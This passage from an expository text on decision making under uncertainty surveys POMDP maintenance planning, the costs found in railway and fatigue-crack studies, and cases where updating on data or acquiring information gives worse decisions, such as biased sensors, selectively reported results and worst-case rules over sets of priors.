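where $c$ is the cost of a step, γ discounts later costs, and $b_{a,z}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$. The second sum is a preposterior analysis, and the formula repeats it at every step.

The number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Bismut and Straub (2021) calculate in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* that one component with three options and three possible observations per step has about 1.6 million strategies over three steps and about $10^{19}$ over four. Working backwards through beliefs avoids listing every strategy, but there are infinitely many beliefs, so modern solvers compute $W_n$ only at a selection of them. This works well for single components, but a structure with many components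 can have $10^{100}$ states or more.

### Cheaper methods

The simplest alternative is to choose the best plan under the prior and keep to it. This ignores all later data.

A second method is to re-optimise after each update, as if no more data would come. The decision maker finds the best fixed plan for the remaining time, takes its first action, observes the result and plans again. Robot engineers call this open-loop feedback control. Lauri and Ritala (2015), in *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation*, cite a theorem that this method's expected result is never worse than the best fixed plan's.

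The QMDP method assumes that the decision maker will know the state exactly from the next step on. It needs little computing, because the analyst solves the problem as if the state were visible and then averages the results over the current belief.

With threshold rules, the analyst chooses the form of the strategy in advance, such as "inspect every $n$ years and repair if the probability of damage is above $q$", and then searches for the best values of $n$ and $q$. The search excludes strategies of any other form.

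The table below shows the expected costs in the repair example. In the last column, the owner must pay a fee of 1 to get an exact inspection.

| Method | Free, exact inspection | Free inspection that finds 40% of damage | Exact inspection to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed on the prior | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Re-optimising as if no more data would come | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| QMDP | 8 | 10.4 | 12 |
| Inspect after year one, repair above 1/3 | 8 | 10.4 | 9 |
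| Full optimisation | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Re-optimising does not help here, because the owner repairs the part at once and has nothing left to adapt. QMDP gives the right action when the inspection is exact, but with the weaker inspection it has the owner wait for information that mostly does not arrive. If the inspection must be ordered, an owner following QMDP never orders it, because the method assumes that the condition will become clear anyway. The owner therefore learns nothing and leaves the part unrepaired.

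### Costs in maintenance studies

Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components*, simulated a component with a growing fatigue crack. The crack is 1 millimetre deep on average at the start, and the component fails if it passes 20 millimetres within 30 years. An inspection detects a 1-millimetre crack 12 per cent of the time and a 20-millimetre crack 92 per cent of the time. They compared a POMDP solution with two rules that repair the component after any detection, and tuned each rule to give its lowest cost:

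| Cost of an inspection, a repair, a failure | POMDP | Inspecting at fixed intervals | Inspecting when the yearly failure probability reaches a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 100, 10,000 | 58.35 | 69.02 | 64.81 |
| 1, 50, 1,000 | 12.45 | 16.28 | 16.43 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the last row, a failure costs too little to justify any inspection, so all three methods do nothing. In the second row, the POMDP strategy sometimes calls for another inspection after a detection, because the crack may be small and a repair costs 50 times as much as an inspection. When Morato and colleagues changed the two rules to repair only after two detections in a row, their costs fell to 14.17 and 13.29. Most of the gap therefore came from a poor repair rule, and the POMDP solution showed how to improve it. The solver took less than a second to find a strategy that beat the rules, though the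 problem had only one component.

The gaps are smaller in other comparisons. Zhang, Castro and Gamiz (2026), in *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability*, simulated 64 cases, and their POMDP strategy cost at most about 6 per cent less than threshold rules. Moradi, Drent and colleagues (2026), in *Risk or Replace*, study components that wear at different, unknown rates. Their rule replaces a component when its wear comes within a safety margin of the failure level, and sets the margin as if the current estimate of the wear rate were exact. In the cases where they could compute the optimal strategy, its cost was not statistically distinguishable from that of their rule. On real wear data, their rule cost less than a POMDP-based strategy. In this study, sensors report the wear in every period, so the owner never has to pay for information.

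Arcieri and colleagues used real monitoring data from the Swiss Federal Railways. A measuring vehicle had recorded the roughness of the track about twice a year between 2008 and 2018, which gave 62 series of 20 readings. From these and the maintenance records, they estimated how track moves between four hidden conditions, from very good to very bad. Every six months, the railway can do nothing, tamp the track (repack the stones under it) for 50 cost units, or renew it for 2,050 to 4,050. Being in a given condition costs between 100 and 8,000 per half-year. They then simulated 25 years of decisions, drawing a new set of plausible model parameters for each run:

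| Strategy | Average cost over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Best actions if the condition were visible | 13,377 |
| QMDP, averaging over all plausible parameters | 14,526 |
| QMDP, using the parameters' posterior means | 14,478 |
| QMDP, using one plausible set of parameters (five tried) | 14,590 to 16,497 |
| Tamping every six months | 16,072 |

Using the readings saves about 10 per cent compared with constant tamping. Seeing the condition exactly would save about 1,150 more, mostly in the early years, before there are enough readings to tell what state the track is in. The difference between 14,526 and 14,478 is within the simulation error. Relying on a single plausible set of parameters, however, can cost as much as ignoring the readings. QMDP suits this problem because the readings arrive without anyone ordering them and the track changes slowly.

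In the follow-up *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the actions, with the parameters fixed at their means. In that setting, the cost was 14,374 with QMDP and 14,677 with a network that received the belief. It was 17,196 and 18,167 with two networks that received only the past readings and actions, even after much longer training.

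All these costs come from simulating the fitted model, not from measurements on real track. They also depend on the railway's estimate of the cost of very bad track, which has to cover delays and the risk of derailment. The data come only from track that needed maintenance in 2019, which may wear faster than the rest of the network.

Bismut and Straub tested re-optimisation on a model of a steel frame for an offshore wind turbine, with 22 points where cracks can form. The best initial rule they found was to inspect nine of the points every seven years. In their example, the first inspection found no damage, and when they re-optimised the rule with the updated model, the best interval rose to nine years. This lowered the expected remaining cost from 16.9 to 15.9. The gain of about 6 per cent is modest, given that their fitted cost estimates had a standard error of about 5 per cent. Each optimisation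 took more than 500 hours of processor time, because it used about 1,600 simulated histories at 20 minutes each.

### Why owners keep fixed schedules

Owners rarely optimise a strategy formally, according to the position paper by Kamariotis and colleagues. Codes usually require bridge inspections at fixed intervals, such as every two or three years. Where safety is at stake, prescriptive rules often leave owners little room to inspect less, so sensors cannot reduce inspection costs unless the rules change. Owners have more freedom over serviceability, which is whether a structure is comfortable and reliable to use.

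Owners also have to trust the new method. Too many false alarms destroy that trust, and many owners expect adopting sensors to mean replacing their whole maintenance strategy with one they can't follow. Kamariotis and colleagues suggest first working out what the current strategy costs, then simulating intermediate strategies that combine visual inspections with sensor data, and adopting these step by step.

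A fixed schedule can also be reasonable on cost alone. In Morato and colleagues' first case, the best fixed interval costs 18 per cent more than the POMDP solution, but for a cheap component the saving may not cover the cost of building the model.

### Switching costs

Switching actions often costs something, so it can be right to keep an action that the data no longer favour. Suppose the firm has already adopted the new process when the results of the four test runs arrive, and going back would cost 10. It should go back only if the posterior mean of θ is below −10, which requires the runs to average below −40, rather than below −20 as when switching is free. If they average −25, the firm should therefore keep the process, even though it would go back if switching were free.

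A firm that still has the old process and would have to pay an extra 10 to change over should adopt the new one only if the mean is above 10. If the mean is between −10 and 10, each firm should keep its current process, even if both have the same beliefs. Money already spent does not affect either choice.

If more data are coming, the firm should require an even lower posterior mean before it goes back. Suppose that half of θ arises in each of two years and that the first year of production reveals θ exactly. If the posterior mean is −15, going back at once has an expected payoff of −10, while keeping the process for a year and then deciding has an expected payoff of −9.1. In this example, the firm should go back immediately only if the mean is below about −16.

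A shared cost can also justify acting earlier. Zhang and colleagues include a set-up cost that the owner pays once per visit, whether the crew replaces one component or two. A worn component that would not justify a visit on its own may therefore be worth replacing when the crew is already there to replace the other one.

### Acting to learn

Sometimes the only way to get data is to act. For example, a trader can only find out how a market reacts to large orders by placing some. Baradel and colleagues describe the best strategy as a compromise between acting to learn and being cautious while the reaction is uncertain.

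Suppose the firm's prior mean for θ were −10 instead of 20, with the same standard deviation of 50, and that only a year of production would reveal θ. As before, half of θ arises in each year. If the firm has to decide once for both years, it should refuse the process. If it can stop after the first year at no cost, it should adopt it. It expects to lose 5 in the first year, but the option of continuing if θ is positive is worth 7.7, so the expected net gain is 2.7. If stopping would cost 10, the expected payoff falls to −2.3 and the firm should refuse.

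Control engineers call this double purpose dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares three kinds of controller. A certainty-equivalent controller treats its current best estimate as exact. A cautious controller allows for its present uncertainty, and a dual controller also allows for what its actions will reveal. A controller that plans only one step ahead never chooses an action in order to learn from it, because its plan includes no later decision that could use the information.

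Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, calculate how much a controller can gain by probing. In their model, the controller tries to keep a hidden quantity near zero, and each reading equals the action times that quantity, plus noise. A certainty-equivalent controller that estimates the quantity to be near zero hardly acts, so its next reading is almost pure noise and it learns little.

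When the readings are uninformative enough, no strategy beats the best fixed plan by more than a constant amount, however long the process runs. When they are informative enough, the certainty-equivalent controller, which treats its current estimates as exact, has an advantage over the fixed plan that grows in proportion to the running time. In a range between these, its advantage stays bounded, but a controller that occasionally takes a larger action to get a clear reading gains an advantage that keeps growing.

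Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove these results only for a system with a single hidden quantity. Certainty-equivalent control is optimal in the classical version of the problem, where the actions do not affect the quality of the readings. The railway is closer to that case, because the measuring vehicle comes whatever the owner decides. Probing matters more to an owner who has to stop a machine and open it to see a crack.

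## When updating gives worse advice than the prior

A decision maker can fix a strategy before an observation, or wait for the result and choose the best action under the posterior distribution. With a single prior distribution and expected payoff as the aim, Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that both routes lead to the same actions. If δ is a strategy and δ(z) is its action after result $z$, its expected payoff before the observation is

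$$\sum_z\sum_\theta u(\delta(z),\theta)\,p(z\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)=\sum_z p(z)\sum_\theta u(\delta(z),\theta)\,p(\theta\mid z).$$

Each term in the sum on the right corresponds to one result and depends only on the action for that result. The best strategy therefore maximises every term, and posterior analysis finds the same maxima one result at a time. For the component with a free test, the best of the four possible strategies is to leave it after a favourable result and adjust it otherwise. This has an expected payoff of 88.1, the same as posterior analysis gave. Doing the opposite after each result is the worst strategy, with an expected payoff of 74.7.

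The proof covers only average results, so a sound update can still lead to a bad choice. If the production process is actually worth 20, there is a 0.21 probability that four test runs will average below −20, and the firm will then reject a good process. That is bad luck, and the runs are still worth 6.3 on average. But if the later choice repeatedly differs from the advance plan, or if acting on the prior would repeatedly have earned more, one of the method's assumptions is false.

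### A biased sensor

A wrong likelihood misleads the advance plan and the later choice equally, so the two still agree. The damage shows only in the results.

The engineer with the beam assumes that the inspection's errors average zero. If the sensor actually reads 1.5 too high, a beam that should have given a reading of 1 gives 2.5. After a correct reading of 1, the failure probability is 0.0297 and the engineer should strengthen the beam, which is also the best action under the prior. After a reading of 2.5, the engineer calculates a failure probability of 0.005 and leaves the beam alone. The expected cost of leaving it alone is 29.7, compared with 10 for strengthening it.

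The next table gives the average cost over all possible beams and readings when the engineer does not know about the bias. Strengthening without an inspection costs 10.

| Sensor reads too high by | Cost with one reading | Cost with unlimited readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 22.7 |

With one reading, the prior keeps half the weight and limits the effect of the bias, so even a sensor with a bias of 1.5 is better than none. More readings from the same sensor don't reduce the bias, but they make the engineer more confident in the wrong value. With unlimited readings, the engineer treats their average as exact and leaves alone every beam whose true margin is above −1.5, which includes nearly all the beams that will fail.

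A single reading will rarely expose the bias. Even with a bias of 3, the expected reading is 6, only 1.4 standard deviations above the 3 that the prior predicts. Over ten similar beams, the average reading would be about 4.5 standard errors above that prediction. That could also mean that the beams are stronger than the engineer thought, so the engineer should test the sensor on a beam with a known margin.

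If no such test is possible, the engineer can treat the bias as a second unknown. If its prior is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, one reading gets a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the engineer leaves the beam as it is only if the reading is above 2.55 instead of 1.93. The standard deviation of the margin stays above 1.06 no matter how many readings follow.

### Results that someone has selected

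Suppose again that the firm's prior mean for θ is −10, so it should refuse the process. The equipment supplier then reports a test run with a gain of more than 40. If the supplier had made only one run, this result would have had a probability of 0.33 and would raise the mean of θ to 14.7, so the firm would adopt the process.

But suppose the supplier kept testing until one run exceeded 40 and did not mention the others. Even a bad process eventually produces such a run, so the report has the same likelihood at every value of θ, and the correct posterior mean is still the prior mean of −10. A firm that treats the reported run as the only one loses 10,000 euros on average, while a firm that ignores the report loses nothing.

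The supplier's stopping rule would do no harm if the firm saw all the runs, just as the stopping rule made no difference in Raiffa's example of nine failures and a success. The problem is that some results are missing. The firm should therefore ask how many runs there were. If it cannot find out, its likelihood should account for how the supplier chose what to report.

### A model that can explain anything

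Sometimes the people in the sample differ from those the decision will affect. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, uses a hypothetical Netflix choice to show how allowing for this difference can lead to worse advice. Netflix can recommend a standard film, which half of its users like, or a personalised one. If the personalised film suits the group, each user likes it with a probability that may vary between users but is at least 0.6. If not, each user likes it with a probability of 1/3. Netflix judges each film by its worst case, so without data it recommends the standard film.

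Suppose that the personalised film does not suit the group, and Netflix has data from users who have seen it, about a third of whom liked it. Maximum likelihood updating, a common rule, keeps only the explanations under which the data are most probable. The "suits" explanation can fit the data closely because it can give every user a different probability of liking the film: 1 for each user who liked it and 0.6 for each one who did not. The likelihood per user is then $1^{1/3}\times0.4^{2/3}$, or 0.543, compared with 0.529 under the true explanation. After 300 users, the data are about 2,200 times as probable under the false explanation as under the true one. Netflix therefore drops the true explanation and recommends the personalised film, so a third of future users will like their recommendation instead of half.

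Cheng reports that Bayesian updating with a uniform prior over all these processes fails in the same way, but the failure depends on the prior. Netflix could instead give each explanation a prior probability of one half and assume that, if the film suits the group, every user's probability of liking it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. It would then expect 80 per cent of users to like a suitable film, so if only a third liked this one, it would soon be convinced that the film is unsuitable.

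Cheng's remedy, called average-then-update, keeps every process whose average probability over the sample is close to the observed frequency. If a third of users liked the film, the rule excludes the "suits" explanation, whose average probability is at least 0.6. If 80 per cent liked it, the rule keeps a process in which every user has a 0.8 probability of liking it, and also one in which half the users have a probability of 0.6 and the others have a probability of 1.

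Cheng also proves a result about choices between an uncertain option and a sure one, for a decision maker who judges by the worst case. Using the data is at least as good as ignoring them in all such choices if and only if the set of remaining explanations still includes the true one. The data can only shrink this set, so the uncertain option's worst case cannot get worse, and the decision maker can only switch from the sure option to the uncertain one. If the set still includes the true explanation, the uncertain option pays at least its worst case, which is better than the sure payoff whenever the decision maker switches. With several uncertain options, there is no such guarantee unless the data identify the true process.

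A small sample can also mislead someone whose prior is deliberately vague. According to the abstract of *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, the resulting posterior can give worse predictions than ignoring the data.

### A set of priors and the worst case

Some decision makers have a set of priors and no reason to prefer any of them. A common rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest. Under this rule, the best plan before an observation can differ from the best choice after it, even if the model is right.

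*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) gives an abstract example that can be restated in medical terms. Two-thirds of patients respond to a drug. The loss is 1 for treating a patient who would not respond, or for not treating one who would. A doctor can see whether each patient has a certain blood marker, but nobody knows how the marker relates to the response. The set of priors contains every possible relation consistent with two-thirds of patients responding.

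| | Worst expected loss, as a plan | Worst expected loss after seeing the marker result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1/3 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 2/3 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before the test, the best plan is to treat everyone. Treating only patients with the marker could go wrong every time, because perhaps only patients without it respond. But once the doctor sees either result, the patient's probability of responding could be anything from 0 to 1, and tossing a coin has the lowest worst-case loss. The doctor knows before the test that the result will change the best action in this way.

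Dilation occurs when every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities for some event. Grünwald and Halpern take a simple example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2 beforehand, but after the first toss it could be anything from 0 to 1. This is reasonable, because the first toss may determine the second.

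Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict over the drug with two games against a bookmaker who picks the distribution that is worst for the decision maker. In the first game, the bookmaker picks it before the observation, and the advance plan is best both before and after the result. In the second, the bookmaker picks it after seeing the result, and the decision maker does best by updating every prior in the set and then choosing the best action. Seeing the result helps the bookmaker too, perhaps more than it helps the decision maker.

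The bookmaker games illustrate the assumptions behind the worst-case rule, even though doctors do not play against bookmakers. After a positive result, the worst case is that no patient with the marker responds, and after a negative result, it is that no patient without the marker responds. These cases cannot both be true, because two-thirds of patients respond.

The conflict disappears if the set contains every combination of what might be true after each result. Grünwald and Halpern prove that some plan that is best in advance is then also best afterwards. They also show that a decision maker can do no better than ignore the observation if, for each overall response rate in the set, the set includes a distribution in which the marker is irrelevant. The drug example meets this condition. The doctor can avoid the problem by recording how patients with and without the marker respond, which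 shrinks the set.

### What information is worth with a set of priors

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) distinguishes two measures that analysts might confuse. The first is the range of the ordinary value of information across the set of priors. The second is how much the information raises the payoff that a worst-case decision maker can guarantee.

Perfect information can be worth more to a worst-case decision maker than to someone who knows the probabilities of the states. Suppose there are two states and two actions, each action yields 1 in its own state and −1 in the other, and nothing is known about the probabilities. If the first state has probability $x$, perfect information is worth $1-|2x-1|$, which is at most 1. A worst-case decision maker can guarantee only −1 without information and 1 with it, so the information is worth 2 to them. If they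 can choose by tossing a coin, the guarantee without information rises to 0 and the value falls to 1.

Iskandar applies both measures to a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy but costs more than standard care. The set consists of twelve prior distributions, built from different sources for the treatment's effect and for two background risks, together with all mixtures of them. The value of perfect information per patient is:

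| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Under the reference prior | £329 |
| Lowest in the set | £84 |
| Highest among the twelve priors | £349 |
| Highest in the set, including mixtures | £514 |
| For a worst-case decision maker | £189 |

Iskandar proves that the lowest value always occurs at one of the original priors, so the analyst can find it by checking those twelve. The highest value occurs where a mixture of two priors makes the treatments tie. Finding it takes a further calculation, and checking only the twelve priors would understate it by a third.

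If a study is worthwhile only when perfect information is worth at least £250 per patient, it is worthwhile under the reference prior but not under other priors in the set. The better treatment also changes, from the new treatment when its effect is estimated from the trial alone to standard care under a more conservative estimate.

### Paying not to know

Under Good's theorem, free information cannot lower the expected payoff. The statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld therefore asked whether someone following a given decision rule would ever pay not to learn something. A worst-case rule can lead a person to do so.

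An example appears in SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), slides from a summer school on imprecise probability. Nothing is known about the probability of an event A. Someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with A. Event E occurs if A happens and the coin lands heads, or if A does not happen and the coin lands tails, so its probability is 1/2 whatever the probability of A. The decision maker can do one of two things:

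- bet on E now, winning $0.75 if it occurs and losing $1.25 if it does not;
- look at the coin for free, and then either bet $1 on E at even odds or pay $0.50 to avoid betting.

The first option has an expected payoff of −$0.25 (the slides print −1/8, but the stakes don't support that figure). After looking at the coin, the decision maker knows only that the probability of E lies between 0 and 1. The even-odds bet could then lose $1 in the worst case, so a decision maker following the rule pays the $0.50. Anticipating this, the decision maker prefers to bet now, on worse terms, without seeing the coin. Yet looking at the coin and then betting at even odds whatever it shows would have an expected payoff of 0.

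One conclusion is that the rule is irrational. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele find both sides of the puzzle compelling: paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, but so does forbidding imprecise beliefs. Good's theorem does not extend to plausible decision rules for such beliefs. They stress that the result depends on how a theory handles a sequence of choices.

Iskandar's results show that, under the worst-case rule, an observation can have negative value only if the decision maker cannot commit to a strategy that ignores it. Suppose that a signal is equally likely to be red or green, that action 0 always yields 0, and that action 1 yields 1 if a hidden state matches the signal and −1 if it does not. The state and signal either always match or never do. Taking action 0 after both signals guarantees 0. But someone who has to act differently after red and after green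 takes action 1 half the time and can guarantee only −1/2.

Information avoidance can arise with a single prior as well as with a set of priors. Neth (2023) argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone with a single prior who maximises expected payoff can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information if they are not certain to update by Bayes' theorem.

The firm could be in this position if its board misused the four test runs by adopting the process only if the gain is statistically significant, which requires an average above about 82. The expected payoff would then be 13.4, compared with 20 for adopting without runs and 26.3 for using the runs properly. If the firm thinks there is more than about a 49 per cent chance that the board will do this, it should refuse the runs even if they are free. A better remedy is for the board to agree beforehand to refuse the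 process only if the runs average below −20.

### When other people know what you know

Information can also do harm because other people respond to it. SIPTA takes an example from Martin Osborne's textbook on game theory, which is easier to follow as a story. A buyer has to choose a general design for a product or one of two special designs. Only one special design suits the market, and each is equally likely to be the right one. At the same time, a supplier has to decide whether to build a plant. The supplier earns 1 without the plant. With it, the supplier earns 2 if the buyer chooses the general design and 0 otherwise. The buyer's payoffs are:

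| Buyer's choice | No plant | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| General design | 0.2 | 2 |
| Right special design | 0.3 | 3 |
| Wrong special design | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer does not know the market, a special design is right only half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.15 or 1.5, so the general design is better in either case. The supplier can work this out, so it builds the plant, and both earn 2.

If the buyer learns which special design suits the market, that design becomes the best choice whatever the supplier does. A supplier who knows the buyer has this information will not build the plant. The supplier then earns 1 and the buyer earns 0.3, so both are worse off than if the buyer had learned nothing. The buyer would have earned 2 without the information, so it loses 1.7. If the buyer learned this secretly, the supplier would still build the plant and the buyer would earn 3, a gain of 1.

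Good's theorem does not apply here because the decision to learn changes the probability that the supplier will build. This can happen without a second person. In another example from the slides, the better of two bets wins with probability 0.75, but making an irrelevant observation lowers that probability to 0.60. An inspection that damages the part it examines could have a similar effect.

Before paying for information, a decision maker should therefore ask who will find out and how they could respond. In the story, the buyer could solve the problem by signing a contract for the general design before learning anything. The buyer would give up the chance of earning 3 but keep the 2.

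### Whether to condition or to commit

When the advance plan and the later choice disagree, some people would always condition, meaning update on the result and choose again, while others would keep to the plan. The drug example is a good test because the model is right, the observation is free and nobody else is involved.

Defenders of conditioning can point out that the plan's guarantee covers patients in general, while the doctor is treating one patient whose result is already in. Following the plan means ignoring that result, even though it is possible that nobody with the marker responds to the drug. In that case, it does not help this patient that two-thirds of all patients do. Defenders can also blame the conflict on the worst-case rule. Grünwald and Halpern describe Walley's alternative, which ranks one strategy at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every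 distribution in the set. Walley showed that conditioning is then the only right way to update. The doctor does not know how the marker relates to response, so after a positive result neither treating nor tossing a coin is better under every distribution. The result therefore leaves the doctor without a ranking instead of reversing a preference.

Those who commit to a plan before seeing the marker can defend it by counting mistakes. Among 300 patients, treating everyone leads to about 100 mistakes and tossing a coin leads to about 150, however the marker works. A doctor who conditions on the marker and then applies the worst-case rule ends up tossing the coin. The doctor knows before seeing any patient that ignoring the marker and treating everyone would lead to fewer mistakes.

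The Monty Hall problem, which Grünwald and Halpern also discuss, shows the same thing. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. A contestant who always switches wins two times in three, however the host chooses when both of the other doors have goats. But because the contestant does not know how the host chooses, the probability that switching wins after a door is opened could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The worst-case rule then gives no reason to prefer switching to tossing a coin between the two closed doors.

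Calibration also supports committing. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they say "30 per cent". Grünwald and Halpern extend this standard to sets of probabilities and prove that a calibrated update rule that is as precise as possible must condition on something, though not necessarily on the exact result. For the drug, the most precise calibrated answer ignores the marker and keeps the probability of a response at 2/3. The doctor who treats everyone therefore acts like someone with a single prior under which the marker is irrelevant. That prior is in the set, and a doctor who held it would choose to treat both before and after seeing the result.
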